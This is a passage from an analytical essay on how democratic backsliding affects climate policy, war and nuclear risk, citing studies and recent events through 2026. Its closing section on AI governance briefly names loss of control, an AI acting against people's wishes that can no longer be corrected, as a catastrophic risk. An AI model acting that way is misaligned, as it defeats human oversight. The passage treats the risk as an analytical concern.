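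In Europe the effect seems to depend on ideology. Jahn studied 28 EU member states and found that emissions grew under right-wing populist governments in north-western and eastern Europe, while left-wing populists in southern Europe had the opposite effect. *Does Populism Hinder the Green Transition?* (Balado-Naves, Llorca and Jamasb, 2026) followed 230 European regions from 1995 to 2022 and found emissions 2.2–4.3% higher under populist prime ministers in its baseline estimates. Right-wing leaders accounted for all of the increase. Balado-Naves and colleagues attribute it mainly to weakening institutions and a temporary economic boost, so the study is some of the most direct evidence that weaker institutions raise emissions. But all the regions of a country share one prime minister, so the study has far fewer independent cases than 230.

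Hungary does not fit a simple account of how democratic backsliding affects climate policy. Orbán's government effectively banned new wind turbines in 2016, yet by 2024 solar panels supplied about a quarter of the country's electricity, one of the highest shares in the world. Clean Energy Wire reports that Orbán described himself as an advocate of climate-friendly power, though policy experts thought him opportunistic. Çevik argues in *Domestic fossil fuel reserves help determine right-wing populist positions on green policies* that right-wing populist parties' positions depend on whether their country relies on its own fossil fuels, and Hungary imports most of its oil and gas.

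Few studies test the effect of backsliding itself. *Does democratic backsliding undermine climate policy?* (Bernauer and Böhmelt, 2025) covers 160 countries from 1991 to 2022. For countries where V-Dem's electoral index had fallen by at least 0.10, it estimates how many climate policies the government would have adopted, and how much the country would have emitted, without the decline. The study found no significant effect on either. Its main estimate was that greenhouse gas emissions per head were about 0.5% higher than without the decline, with a margin of error from a small decrease to an increase of about 1.5%. The result was similar for right-wing governments alone. When backsliding was measured with the Liberal Democracy Index instead, emissions were about 0.8% higher, but the statistical evidence for that was weak.

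This is good evidence against a large, general effect so far, but the study could have missed some kinds of damage. Bernauer and Böhmelt counted new policies but not repeals, so a government that stopped enforcing its old laws would score no worse. They also left out emissions from clearing forests. Brazil's worst climate damage under Jair Bolsonaro came from failing to enforce existing laws and from clearing forests.

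### Deforestation in Brazil

Bolsonaro became president of Brazil in January 2019 after promising to open the Amazon to farming and mining. Within two months his environment minister, Ricardo Salles, had dismissed 21 of the 27 state heads of Ibama, the agency that enforces environmental law. A new rule sent environmental fines to conciliation hearings, few of which took place, so most new cases stalled. The government cut the national environmental council from 96 members to 23, which left civil society groups with four seats. It also dissolved the committees that ran the Amazon Fund, through which Norway and Germany paid for forest protection, and the fund stopped financing new projects.

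When Brazil's national space research institute, INPE, reported in mid-2019 that forest clearing had risen sharply, Bolsonaro called its figures lies and fired its director, Ricardo Galvão. INPE kept publishing, but its 2021 report, dated 27 October, did not appear until after the UN climate conference ended that November.

INPE measures clearing from satellite images over twelve months from August to July. The figures below are rounded.

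| Year to July | Area cleared in the Amazon (km²) | President |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7,500 | Michel Temer |
| 2019 | 10,100 | Temer, then Bolsonaro from January |
| 2020 | 10,900 | Bolsonaro |
| 2021 | 13,000 | Bolsonaro |
| 2022 | 11,600 | Bolsonaro |
| 2023 | 9,100 | Bolsonaro, then Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva from January |
| 2024 | 6,500 | Lula |
| 2025 | 5,800 | Lula |
| 2026 | 3,300 | Lula |

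Argus Media's *Brazil's Amazon deforestation lowest since 2012* (2025) notes that the 2021 figure was the peak. The latest figure, from INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2026 é de 3.335 km²* (2026), is a preliminary estimate and the lowest since records began in 1988.

Lula revived the Amazon Fund on his first day in office, and his government resumed fining illegal clearing and seizing equipment. Mongabay's *Amazon deforestation on pace to be the lowest on record, says Brazil* (2026) reports that 70 of the 81 municipalities with the most clearing had joined a federal programme against it. During Lula's first presidency in the 2000s, clearing also fell by three-quarters from its peak (Ritchie 2026, *Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon falls to its lowest year on record*). Clearing has also fallen to a record low in the Cerrado, the savannah to the south-east, so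 farmers do not seem to have simply moved there.

Deforestation in the Amazon also depends on factors other than who is president. Clearing had been rising since 2012, well before Bolsonaro took office, after Congress forgave much past illegal clearing. High beef and soy prices and a weak currency also made new farmland more profitable during his term. The recent clearing figures also leave out some of the damage. Inside Climate News' *Amazon Deforestation at Eight-Year Low, Report Shows* (2026) reports that clearing fell by 36% between August 2025 and March 2026, but the number of wildfires rose by more than 30%.

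A government can choose to enforce forest law weakly without undermining democracy. Firing Galvão and emptying the council were closer to backsliding, because they removed people who could expose or contest that choice. Courts offered some protection, though slowly. The Supreme Court did not order the government to reactivate the Amazon Fund until November 2022, after Bolsonaro had lost the election.

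The election was the most important check. In 2025 the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro of plotting a coup to stay in power after his defeat. If he had succeeded, forest clearing would probably not have fallen. Lula won another close election in October 2026, so his policies survived. PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026) reports that the losing candidate, Bolsonaro's son Flávio, refused to concede and asked for the result to be annulled.

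### The case for environmental authoritarianism

Some writers think democracy is too slow to deal with climate change. The political scientist Mark Beeson argued in *The coming of environmental authoritarianism* (2010) that environmental damage in East Asia would probably strengthen authoritarian rule there. He suggested that a "good" authoritarianism, which forbids unsustainable behaviour, might become essential.

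In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (2022), the philosopher Ross Mittiga argued that a legitimate government must above all keep its people safe. He held that elections and individual rights also matter but may have to give way in an emergency, as many people accepted during pandemic lockdowns. If climate change became a comparable threat and democratic methods could not deal with it, a government might legitimately restrict what people eat or bar climate deniers from office. Mittiga presented this as a reason to act early, while governments can still avoid such measures, rather than as a recommendation.

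China is the usual example of what an authoritarian government could do about climate change. In 2024 it installed about 277 gigawatts of solar power, more than the rest of the world combined, and its factories have made panels cheap worldwide. Planners who do not face elections can support an industry for decades, and residents have few ways to block a power line.

But China also burns more than half of the world's coal, and in the same year it began building about 95 gigawatts of new coal plants, the most in a decade. Its leaders want secure energy and industrial growth, and solar power serves both aims without requiring them to give up coal. Democracies also helped create the solar industry, since German subsidies provided much of the early demand for Chinese panels. Britain has kept its courts and elections intact while roughly halving its emissions since 1990 and closing its last coal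 power station in 2024.

In *Rejecting Eco-Authoritarianism, Again* (2015), the philosopher Dan Shahar objected that nothing ensures that an authoritarian ruler will care about the environment or manage it well. The governments of Russia and Saudi Arabia hold concentrated power and use it to sell oil and gas. A ruler who does care still needs accurate information. In 2016, officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an stuffed cotton into air-quality monitors to lower the pollution readings. The next year, authorities in northern China banned coal stoves before many villages had gas heating, and some schoolchildren had lessons outside because it was warmer in the sun than in their classrooms.

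Mittiga's comparison with the pandemic also has a weakness, because most lockdowns lasted weeks or months, while cutting emissions to zero will take decades. A leader who held emergency powers for that long could declare the emergency permanent. His argument also requires that authoritarian measures work where democratic ones fail, which Lindvall and Karlsson's review does not support. Climate Change Leadership, their research group in Uppsala, concluded that the poor record of today's democracies is a reason to strengthen democracy.

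### American climate policy since 2025

The United States has reversed much of its climate policy since President Trump returned to office. Most of the largest changes were made through ordinary uses of power, but some of the smaller ones weakened checks on that power.

Leaving the Paris Agreement was an ordinary policy choice. President Obama joined in 2016 without a Senate vote, President Trump left in 2020, President Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. That month Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention, a more contentious step because the Senate had approved that treaty. The Constitution does not specify whether a president can withdraw from such a treaty unilaterally. Congress itself cut tax credits for wind, solar and electric cars in July 2025.

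The most important change came in February 2026, when the EPA revoked its "endangerment finding", the formal conclusion it reached in 2009 that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding was the legal basis for limits on emissions from vehicles. The EPA argued mainly that the Clean Air Act does not authorise it to regulate emissions because of global climate change. It had published a proposal and taken public comments, as the law requires, and health and environmental groups then challenged the decision in court. An elected government that campaigned against climate rules can revoke such a finding with every check on its power in place. The revocation may still be very hard to undo, because if the Supreme Court accepts the EPA's reading of the law, a later president could not restore the limits without Congress.

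The treatment of climate science is more worrying for democracy. In April 2025 the administration dismissed the nearly 400 scientists and other experts who were writing the next National Climate Assessment, a report that Congress requires every four years. The Energy Department recruited five researchers known for doubting mainstream climate science to write its own report. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken a law requiring such groups to be balanced and to work in public. These steps made it harder for Congress and voters to judge the government's policy.

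The administration also weakened protection from disasters. In April 2025 it cancelled a programme that helped towns prepare for floods and storms, overriding Congress, which had provided the money. A judge ruled the cancellation unlawful that December, but by then towns had lost months of work.

### Climate change as a global catastrophe

Climate change is itself a global catastrophic risk on a broad definition. The UN Environment Programme estimated in November 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, enough to cause serious harm on every inhabited continent. Extinction or permanent collapse is much less likely. Ord's personal judgement was that the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century is about 1 in 1,000 from climate change, compared with 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp et al., 2022) argued that researchers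 have neglected the worst cases, particularly warming above 3°C and the famines and wars that might follow.

The effects on emissions found in the studies of backsliding are too small to change these odds much. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C. The world emits about 42 billion tonnes a year, so if every country emitted 5% more for 20 years, the extra warming would be about 0.02°C. A ten-year delay in cutting global emissions would add about ten times as much. Backsliding would therefore matter far more if it broke up international cooperation or slowed the spread of clean technology than if it raised emissions by a few per cent in the countries where it happened.

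Climate change may also contribute to other catastrophes by straining societies. Failed harvests and extreme heat can displace people and leave governments with less to spend on other dangers. Climate change can also make existing disputes more dangerous. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, depend on the rivers of the Indus basin, whose flow will change as Himalayan glaciers melt. In April 2025, after a terrorist attack in Kashmir, India suspended the treaty under which the two countries had shared those rivers since 1960.

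## War, nuclear weapons and arms races

In May 2025, two weeks after India suspended the Indus treaty, it fired missiles at targets in Pakistan. The two countries traded missile and drone strikes for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between them could kill more than 2 billion people, mostly through famine, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide. They estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion.

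Political scientists have studied the link between democracy and war for decades, so there is far more evidence here than for pandemics or climate change. But most studies compare types of government, and few test whether a country becomes more likely to fight after its checks on power weaken.

### Peace between democracies

Democracies have fought many wars, but almost none against each other. In 1964 the researcher Dean Babst examined 116 major wars from 1789 to 1941 and found none between two independent countries with elected governments. Later researchers confirmed this pattern, known as the democratic peace, by comparing pairs of countries year by year. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a Stanford review of this research, calls it one of the few "law-like" regularities in international relations.

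Democracies rarely fight each other, but they are not especially peaceful toward autocracies. In June 2025, for example, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

The finding that democracies rarely fight each other is strongest for established democracies. In 1999 Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil, in Kashmir, and about a thousand or more soldiers died in the fighting. Both countries had elected governments and nuclear weapons. But Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, had planned the operation, and the prime minister later said that the army had not properly informed him. Musharraf overthrew him that October. Kargil counts as a war between democracies only if a country can be a democracy when its elected leader does not control the army.

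Voters may be part of the reason democracies rarely fight each other. Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, tested this in experiments with about 2,000 people in Britain and the United States. Each person read about a country that was close to building its first nuclear bomb, then said whether their own country should attack its nuclear sites. The researchers randomly varied whether the country was described as a democracy, along with details such as its trade and alliances. About 34% of British respondents supported attacking an autocracy and 21% a democracy. Among Americans, the figures were about 53% and 42%. People saw the democracy as less threatening and thought attacking it was more immoral, but they did not expect the attack to do their own country more harm or to be more likely to fail.

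Many respondents would still have attacked a democracy, and answering a survey is very different from making a cabinet decision. A similar experiment in China, *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, found that the public there was just as reluctant to use force against democracies. Public reluctance alone therefore cannot explain the democratic peace, and it matters only where leaders have to pay attention to it.

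Goldsmith and colleagues (2017) argued that a strong opposition makes leaders consider the political damage they would suffer from starting a conflict, and that the damage is greatest when the target is a democracy, because such a war is hard to justify. If they are right, backsliding could weaken the democratic peace well before a country stops being a democracy, since weakening the opposition is one of the first things backsliding leaders do.

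### Objections and replies

The oldest objection is that there were too few cases. War is rare, and until 1945 so were democracies. Suppose a typical pair of countries has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going to war in any year. Among 50 pairs of democracies over 20 years, there would be a 37% chance of no wars even if democracy made no difference. David Spiro made a version of this argument in 1994. It has weakened as peaceful decades have accumulated. Researchers can also count smaller clashes, which are much more common than wars. Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali found in 1989 that pairs of democracies had fewer of these too.

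Other critics accept that democracies rarely fight each other but doubt that democracy is the reason. After 1945 most democracies were allies against the Soviet Union, so they had good reason not to fight each other whatever their form of government. In 1994 Christopher Layne examined crises in which democracies had nearly gone to war, such as the dispute between Britain and the United States over Venezuela's border in 1895–96. He found that leaders backed down because of military power and national interest, and he saw little sign of respect for a fellow democracy. Erik Gartzke attributed the peace to trade, wealth and open financial markets.

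*Does Democracy Cause Peace?* (Ray 1998) concluded that shared Cold War interests could not account for most of the peace among democracies. The record of communist states supports this conclusion, because having a common enemy did not stop them from attacking one another. The Soviet Union invaded its allies Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and China invaded Vietnam in 1979. Peace among democracies has also outlasted the Soviet Union by more than three decades.

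In the most thorough statistical reply, a 2021 study, Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs to fully explain the peace between democracies. By this measure, the link between democracy and peace is about five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer. But the calculation does not rule out that peace makes democracy easier. A country with settled borders needs a smaller army, and its leaders have fewer excuses for emergency powers.

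In his 2017 review, *Is Democracy a Cause of Peace?*, Dan Reiter concluded that democracy causes peace, at least between democracies, but that other factors do too, and that peace probably also helps democracy. A rise in international tension could therefore cause both backsliding and war, which would make backsliding look more dangerous than it is.

In the 1990s, Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder argued that countries partway to democracy are especially likely to go to war. Politicians in such countries need popular support, and when courts, parties and the press are weak, they can win it by stirring up nationalism. Slobodan Milošević's Serbia is an example. Mansfield and Snyder's early results suggested that countries moving towards autocracy were also somewhat more likely to fight than stable ones.

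Backsliding could raise the risk of war by creating more half-democracies, if these are the most dangerous regimes. International IDEA takes this view in its 2026 report, warning that countries in the "messy middle" between autocracy and consolidated democracy have the highest risk of conflict. The evidence that this holds for wars between states is fragile. Vipin Narang and Rebecca Nelson showed in 2009 that the link Mansfield and Snyder had found between unfinished democratic transitions and war depended entirely on wars around the break-up of the Ottoman Empire before 1914. Other research on the messy middle is mostly about civil wars, and James Vreeland found in 2008 that much of it used a measure of democracy that gave countries middling scores partly because they had political violence. Some of the link with civil war was therefore built into the measure.

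### Why fewer democratic pairs need not mean much more war

International IDEA's *Democratic decline and conflict* (2026), a commentary by Alexander Hudson, concludes from the democratic peace that as democracy declines, fewer pairs of countries are almost certain not to fight each other.

The number of pairs of democracies falls faster than the number of democracies. V-Dem's 87 democracies form 3,741 pairs, 23% of all pairs among the 179 countries it covers. If nine of the 87 (about a tenth) became autocracies, the number of democratic pairs would fall by about a fifth, to 3,003.

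But wars would increase by much less than a fifth, because most pairs of countries have neither the means nor a reason to fight. Botswana and Uruguay, for example, would stay at peace even if democracy weakened in both. Suppose that only 600 pairs could realistically go to war, that 100 of them are democratic and never do, and that each of the other 500 has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year. The world would then have a new war every two years on average. If backsliding made 20 of the democratic pairs as likely to fight as the other 500, the expected number of wars would rise by 4%.

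Even 4% may be too high in this example. Former democracies keep their trade, alliances and settled borders for some time. Some studies also find that a democracy and an autocracy are more likely to fight each other than two autocracies are, so a democracy surrounded by autocracies may face less risk of war with them if it becomes an autocracy itself.

The average across pairs of countries also obscures the pairs that matter most for global catastrophe. A break between the United States and its European allies would be far more dangerous than a dozen failures of the democratic peace among small, distant countries. In January 2026 President Trump pressed Denmark, a NATO ally, to give up Greenland, and did not rule out using force until later that month. V-Dem still classed both countries as democracies. The dispute ended without violence, as the democratic peace would predict, but few Europeans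 had thought such a threat possible.

### Leaders whom nobody can restrain

A leader's colleagues can prevent a war, even in an autocracy. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), political scientist Jessica Weeks compared autocracies where colleagues could do this with those where they could not. She studied which governments started military disputes, from threats and shows of force to full wars, between 1946 and 1999.

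Weeks sorted autocracies by whether anyone inside the regime could punish the leader, and by whether those people were civilians or soldiers. In a party-led autocracy, senior civilians can remove a leader whose risky decisions fail. The Soviet leadership removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, partly because of his recklessness over Cuba. In a junta, fellow officers can do the same, but they tend to be more willing to use force. Argentina's junta seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, and the generals removed their leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, within days of losing them. Under personalist rule, nobody inside the regime can punish the leader. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for over a decade after losing the 1991 war over Kuwait.

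Party-led autocracies were no more likely than democracies to start disputes, while juntas and personalist regimes both started more. This suggests that, at least for starting conflicts, accountability to somebody matters more than elections. It also helps explain why simple comparisons of democracies with autocracies often show little difference.

However, personalist leaders may differ from other leaders in ways besides facing fewer constraints. Many came to power by violence, and may have been unusually willing to use it even before they were free of constraints. Personalist rule may also be more common in dangerous regions. Weeks adjusted for military power, alliances and distance, among other things, but no adjustment can fully separate the effect of the leader from the effect of the system.

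The comparison suggests that backsliding is particularly dangerous when an elected leader fills the party, the army and the intelligence services with dependants. Such a leader has moved much closer to the regimes that start the most disputes than one who packs the constitutional court but still answers to a strong party, even if both countries have lost the same number of points on V-Dem's index.

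### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Vladimir Putin's decision to invade Ukraine in February 2022 is the clearest recent case of an unchecked leader making a disastrous misjudgement. Russian planners assumed that their forces would take Kyiv within days and that most Ukrainians would not resist. Many Russian soldiers learned they were going to war only shortly before crossing the border, and supply columns soon ran short of fuel.

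Three days before the invasion of Ukraine, Russian television showed Putin questioning the members of his security council one by one. When Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, hesitated, Putin told him to speak plainly, and Naryshkin became flustered and agreed to more than Putin had asked for. The FSB, the security service responsible for intelligence on Ukraine, had reportedly told Putin that the Ukrainian government would collapse. In March 2022 the White House said Putin's advisers were too afraid to tell him how badly the war was going.

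American officials, who had no reason to flatter Putin, also expected Kyiv to fall quickly, so fear was not the only cause of the misjudgment. Reuters reported that Putin rejected a deal his aide Dmitry Kozak had negotiated to keep Ukraine out of NATO. In a 2021 essay, Putin had argued that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. He may have heard accurate warnings and dismissed them because they contradicted his beliefs. Either way, no parliament or party could make him reconsider.

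Elected governments have also gone to war on bad intelligence. In 2003 the United States and Britain, with the approval of Congress and the House of Commons, invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. Democratic checks let critics object and later exposed the mistake, but they did not prevent it.

### Who tries to build nuclear weapons

For years, researchers found that whether a country was a democracy or an autocracy made almost no difference to whether it tried to build nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France, Israel and India all built them under elected governments. Some researchers thought democracy might encourage nuclear weapons programmes, because the bomb is popular with voters in countries such as India and France.

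Way and Weeks (2014) argued in *Making It Personal* that these comparisons hid large differences among autocracies. A personalist leader has more to gain from a nuclear weapon, because it can deter a foreign power from overthrowing the regime as well as from invading the country. The leader also has less to fear from sanctions, because nobody at home can punish him for the hardship they cause.

Way and Weeks measured personalist rule mainly with eight questions from Geddes's research on autocracies. In their 2012 draft, which covers 1946 to 2009, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4% to 7% of the years observed, depending on whose dates for the programmes they used. For all other governments, the figure was 2.1% to 2.7%. After statistical adjustments, the odds of pursuing nuclear weapons were about five times as high for personalist regimes in one of the main models.

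Way and Weeks deliberately left some common adjustments, such as for past conflicts, out of their main models. Personalist leaders get into more conflicts, and conflicts make nuclear weapons more attractive, so adjusting for past conflicts would remove part of the effect Way and Weeks were trying to measure. When they added such adjustments as a check, the link between personalist rule and the pursuit of nuclear weapons remained.

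Only about twenty countries have ever had a serious nuclear weapons programme, so a few rulers such as Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi strongly affect these results. Their fates also suggest that foreign threats explain some of the pattern. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* points out that countries may value nuclear weapons more if they cannot match advanced Western forces. Gaddafi gave up his programme in 2003, and rebels with NATO air support overthrew him eight years later. North Korea's government, which kept its programme, is still in power.

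Braut-Hegghammer, in *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, notes that personalist leaders are more likely to seek nuclear weapons but less likely to get them. McDermott (2023), in *Psychology, Leaders and New Deterrence Dilemmas*, attributes the failures to weak bureaucracies and leaders who promote people for loyalty over competence. When Libya surrendered its nuclear equipment, much of it was still in crates. A weak state therefore offers some protection against a reckless leader, but leaders of backsliding democracies often inherit a capable state with trained engineers and a working nuclear industry.

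### How secrecy feeds an arms race

Two countries can end up in an arms race that neither wants. If one builds missiles to protect itself, the other cannot tell whether they are for defence or attack, so it builds its own. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Secrecy makes the dilemma worse, because each side has to guess what the other is doing and a wrong guess could be fatal.

In the late 1950s the Soviet Union hid how many long-range missiles it had, and Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages. American analysts feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful, but by then the United States had committed itself to a huge expansion of its own arsenal, and it eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. American democracy did not help much in this case, because John F.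 Kennedy had campaigned on the supposed "missile gap" in 1960 and competition for votes made the worst case more persuasive.

A small model shows how doubt about a rival can lead a country to arm when it would otherwise show restraint. Suppose two countries have signed a treaty to limit their missiles, and each secretly chooses whether to keep the treaty or arm. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for the first country. The same numbers apply to the second country with the roles reversed.

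| | Rival keeps the treaty | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| First country keeps the treaty | 4 | 0 |
| First country arms | 3 | 2 |

Both states do best if they keep the treaty, which saves money and lowers the risk of war. A state does worst if it keeps the treaty while its rival secretly arms.

Let p be the first country's estimate of the chance that its rival will keep the treaty. On average, keeping the treaty is worth 4p to the first country, and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Keeping the treaty is therefore better only if p is above two-thirds. At 80% trust, keeping it is worth 3.2 and arming 2.8. At 60%, keeping it is worth 2.4 and arming 2.6, so the country arms, although it would still prefer that both sides kept the treaty. The rival can make the same calculation, and if it expects the first country to lose trust and arm, it has reason to arm first.

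Inspections can help even if they don't raise trust. Suppose they would catch cheating early enough for the first country to catch up, raising the value of its worst outcome from 0 to 1. Keeping the treaty is then worth 1 + 3p, and is the better choice whenever p is above one-half. The country now keeps the treaty at 60% trust.

Whether trust leads to restraint depends on the payoffs. If a government would rather arm alone than have both sides keep the treaty, trusting the other side will not make it show restraint in a single round. It would need to fear losing the benefits of future cooperation.

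Democratic backsliding can make rivals less confident that a country will keep its arms agreements. When a legislature stops examining the military budget and journalists stop investigating the army, rivals lose some of the evidence that the country is complying. A leader who controls the legislature can also abandon a treaty without warning. But rivals can replace much of the lost evidence with satellites and inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union, which was never a democracy, agreed on limits to their nuclear arsenals from 1972 onwards, and at first they checked compliance mostly by satellite. Without such outside checks, a closed government can cheat on a huge scale, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme.

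### Whether democracies make more believable threats

James Fearon argued in 1994 that democracies have an advantage in international crises. Leaders who make a public threat and then back down look weak, and voters can punish them for it. Because bluffing is riskier for elected leaders, rivals should take their threats more seriously. Two democracies should therefore find it easier to judge each other's intentions and settle a dispute before it turns violent. Leaders who no longer fear losing elections would lose this advantage.

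Early tests seemed to support Fearon, because democracies' opponents gave way more often. But Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser pointed out in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012) that many cases in the standard data, including border incidents and seizures of fishing boats, involved no real threat. They used a new collection of 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state made a demand of another and threatened force, and found that democracies were no more successful than other governments.

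Defenders of the view that democracies make more believable threats can reply that these threats could still fail as often as those of autocracies if democratic leaders choose to make them mostly in hard cases. But elected leaders also have ways to avoid political damage when they bluff. In 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a "red line", but the need for Congress's consent made his threat less believable. After an attack killed hundreds of people the following year, he asked Congress to approve air strikes, found little support and accepted a Russian plan to remove the weapons.

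Weeks found in 2008 that party-led autocracies and juntas could signal resolve about as well as democracies, because insiders could punish a leader for backing down. Personalist regimes were the main exception. As with starting conflicts, the effect of backsliding on credibility therefore probably depends on whether anyone can still remove the leader. The evidence that democracies are generally more credible is weak.

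### Who can order a nuclear launch

Democratic checks are weakest when they would matter most, in the decision to use nuclear weapons. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone's agreement, and Congress and the courts have no part in the process. A military aide carrying the necessary documents stays close to the president at all times. The president uses a code card to prove his identity to a military command centre, which sends the order to the crews, and land-based missiles can launch within minutes.

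Officers may refuse an illegal order, but the system makes refusal difficult. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major in training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him. Since 2016 some members of Congress have tried without success to pass a law requiring a declaration of war before a president could use nuclear weapons first. Opponents of such limits mainly argue that a president may have only minutes to respond to an incoming attack, and that rivals might doubt a threat that depended on a vote.

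In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a briefcase for communicating about a nuclear launch. Outside experts are unsure whether the president needs either of the others to agree. Since Putin appoints and dismisses both, needing their agreement may constrain him little in practice.

China's nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and other party leaders would probably take part in a decision to use them. For decades, China also kept most of its warheads separate from its missiles, so a launch would have taken time and involved many people. Both restraints have weakened. China now seems to keep some missiles ready to fire. By late January 2026, investigations and expulsions had left only Xi and one other active member on a commission that had started with seven.

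The formal rules in the United States therefore differ little from those in Russia or China. Democracy can still reduce the danger before an order is given, through voters who reject a reckless candidate and advisers who feel free to argue. The advisers may be the weaker safeguard. In February 2025 Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and his defence secretary replaced the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force, who advise commanders on whether orders are legal. Presidents are entitled to choose their senior officers, but if officers conclude that raising a legal objection will end their careers, that removes one of the few restraints on an order that no court could review in time.

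### Arms control after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Its expiry left the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century.

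New START had lost much of its value before it ended. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year, without inspections, if the United States did the same. When the treaty ended, Trump called for a new and better one instead of an extension.

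In the model, losing the inspections made it more dangerous to trust a rival that cheats, and the invasion of Ukraine reduced trust. If unchecked rule helped cause the invasion, it also helped end the treaty. But democratic governments had already done considerable damage to arms control. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and, after Russian violations, the treaty banning medium-range missiles in 2019. Checks on a president also make it harder to join an agreement, as well as to break one. The US constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and in 1999 the Senate rejected a nuclear test ban treaty that President Clinton had signed.

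The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated these arsenals for January 2025, including retired warheads that were waiting for dismantlement:

| Country | Warheads |
|---|---|
| Russia | 5,459 |
| United States | 5,177 |
| China | 600 |
| France | 290 |
| United Kingdom | 225 |
| India | 180 |
| Pakistan | 170 |
| Israel | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 |

China's arsenal has grown fastest, and the US Defense Department expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. China has never accepted limits on its forces, arguing that the United States and Russia should cut their larger arsenals first. A treaty among all three would be harder to negotiate than New START, since each country would worry about the other two combining against it.

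### Regime change, rivalry and technology

The world has become more violent as it has become less democratic. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026) reports more active conflicts involving states than at any time since the Second World War and ten consecutive years of rising military spending. Vision of Humanity's *Behind the evolution to a less peaceful world* puts that spending at $2.7 trillion a year and reports that 97 of 163 countries now devote a larger share of their economies to it than they did a year earlier.

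Conflict and democratic backsliding do not always rise together. Hudson notes that the numbers of conflicts and backsliding countries have both risen since about 2010. But in the 1990s, the number of conflicts rose while democracy was spreading. The collapse of the Soviet Union helped cause both, which shows how a change in the balance of power can affect democracy and war at once. Many of today's conflicts are civil wars with foreign involvement, to which the democratic peace does not apply.

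The Institute for Economics & Peace attributes the decline in peace to a shift in global power, the spread of conflicts across borders, and the rapid spread of autonomous weapons and AI-assisted targeting. It does not list democratic backsliding as a cause.

The dispute over Kashmir has repeatedly brought India and Pakistan into conflict. They fought at Kargil in 1999 and massed hundreds of thousands of troops along their border in 2001–02, when India was a democracy according to V-Dem's data. They clashed again in 2019 and 2025, when the same data classed India as an electoral autocracy. In 2025 they relied heavily on drones and long-range missiles, which let each side strike deep inside the other's territory without sending in troops. Anyone comparing only the earliest and latest of these crises could easily mistake the effect of new weapons for the effect of backsliding.

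China's nuclear expansion is harder to interpret. It has sped up under Xi, who has gathered more personal power than any Chinese leader since Mao, so it fits the research on personalist rule. A simpler explanation is that China is responding to improvements in American missile defences and precise conventional weapons, because a small arsenal might not survive a first strike. A Chinese government with more internal checks might well have made the same choice.

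The danger of a major war probably depends mostly on rivalry and technology, while checks on leaders affect how well governments handle that danger. The evidence is strongest for two fairly specific claims: established democracies rarely fight each other, and leaders whom nobody can remove start more conflicts. A general decline in democracy scores is a much weaker sign of war risk than the arrival of personalist rule in a country with nuclear weapons or a dangerous rivalry.

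Backsliding in the United States could also lead more democracies to acquire nuclear weapons. Many countries have not built them because they rely on an American promise to defend them. An ally may doubt that promise if it depends on one person's mood, though policy disagreements can cause the same doubt even when all the checks on presidential power are intact. In March 2025, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said his country should consider options related to nuclear weapons, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, offered to discuss extending French nuclear protection to other European countries. About three-quarters of South Koreans told pollsters that year that they wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons.

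## Governing advanced AI when checks are weak

Private companies build the most advanced AI, unlike nuclear weapons, all of which governments control. Checks on executive power therefore affect AI safety largely through how a government treats those companies, including whether it tests their models honestly, protects employees who report problems, and lets the companies refuse work they consider dangerous.

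Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe in three main ways, apart from helping a government seize or keep power. In an accident, an AI system does serious harm that nobody intended, for example because people rely on it for a task it cannot do safely. In a loss of control, people can no longer constrain or correct an AI acting against their wishes. In catastrophic misuse, someone uses AI to cause mass harm, for example by engineering a virus with its help.

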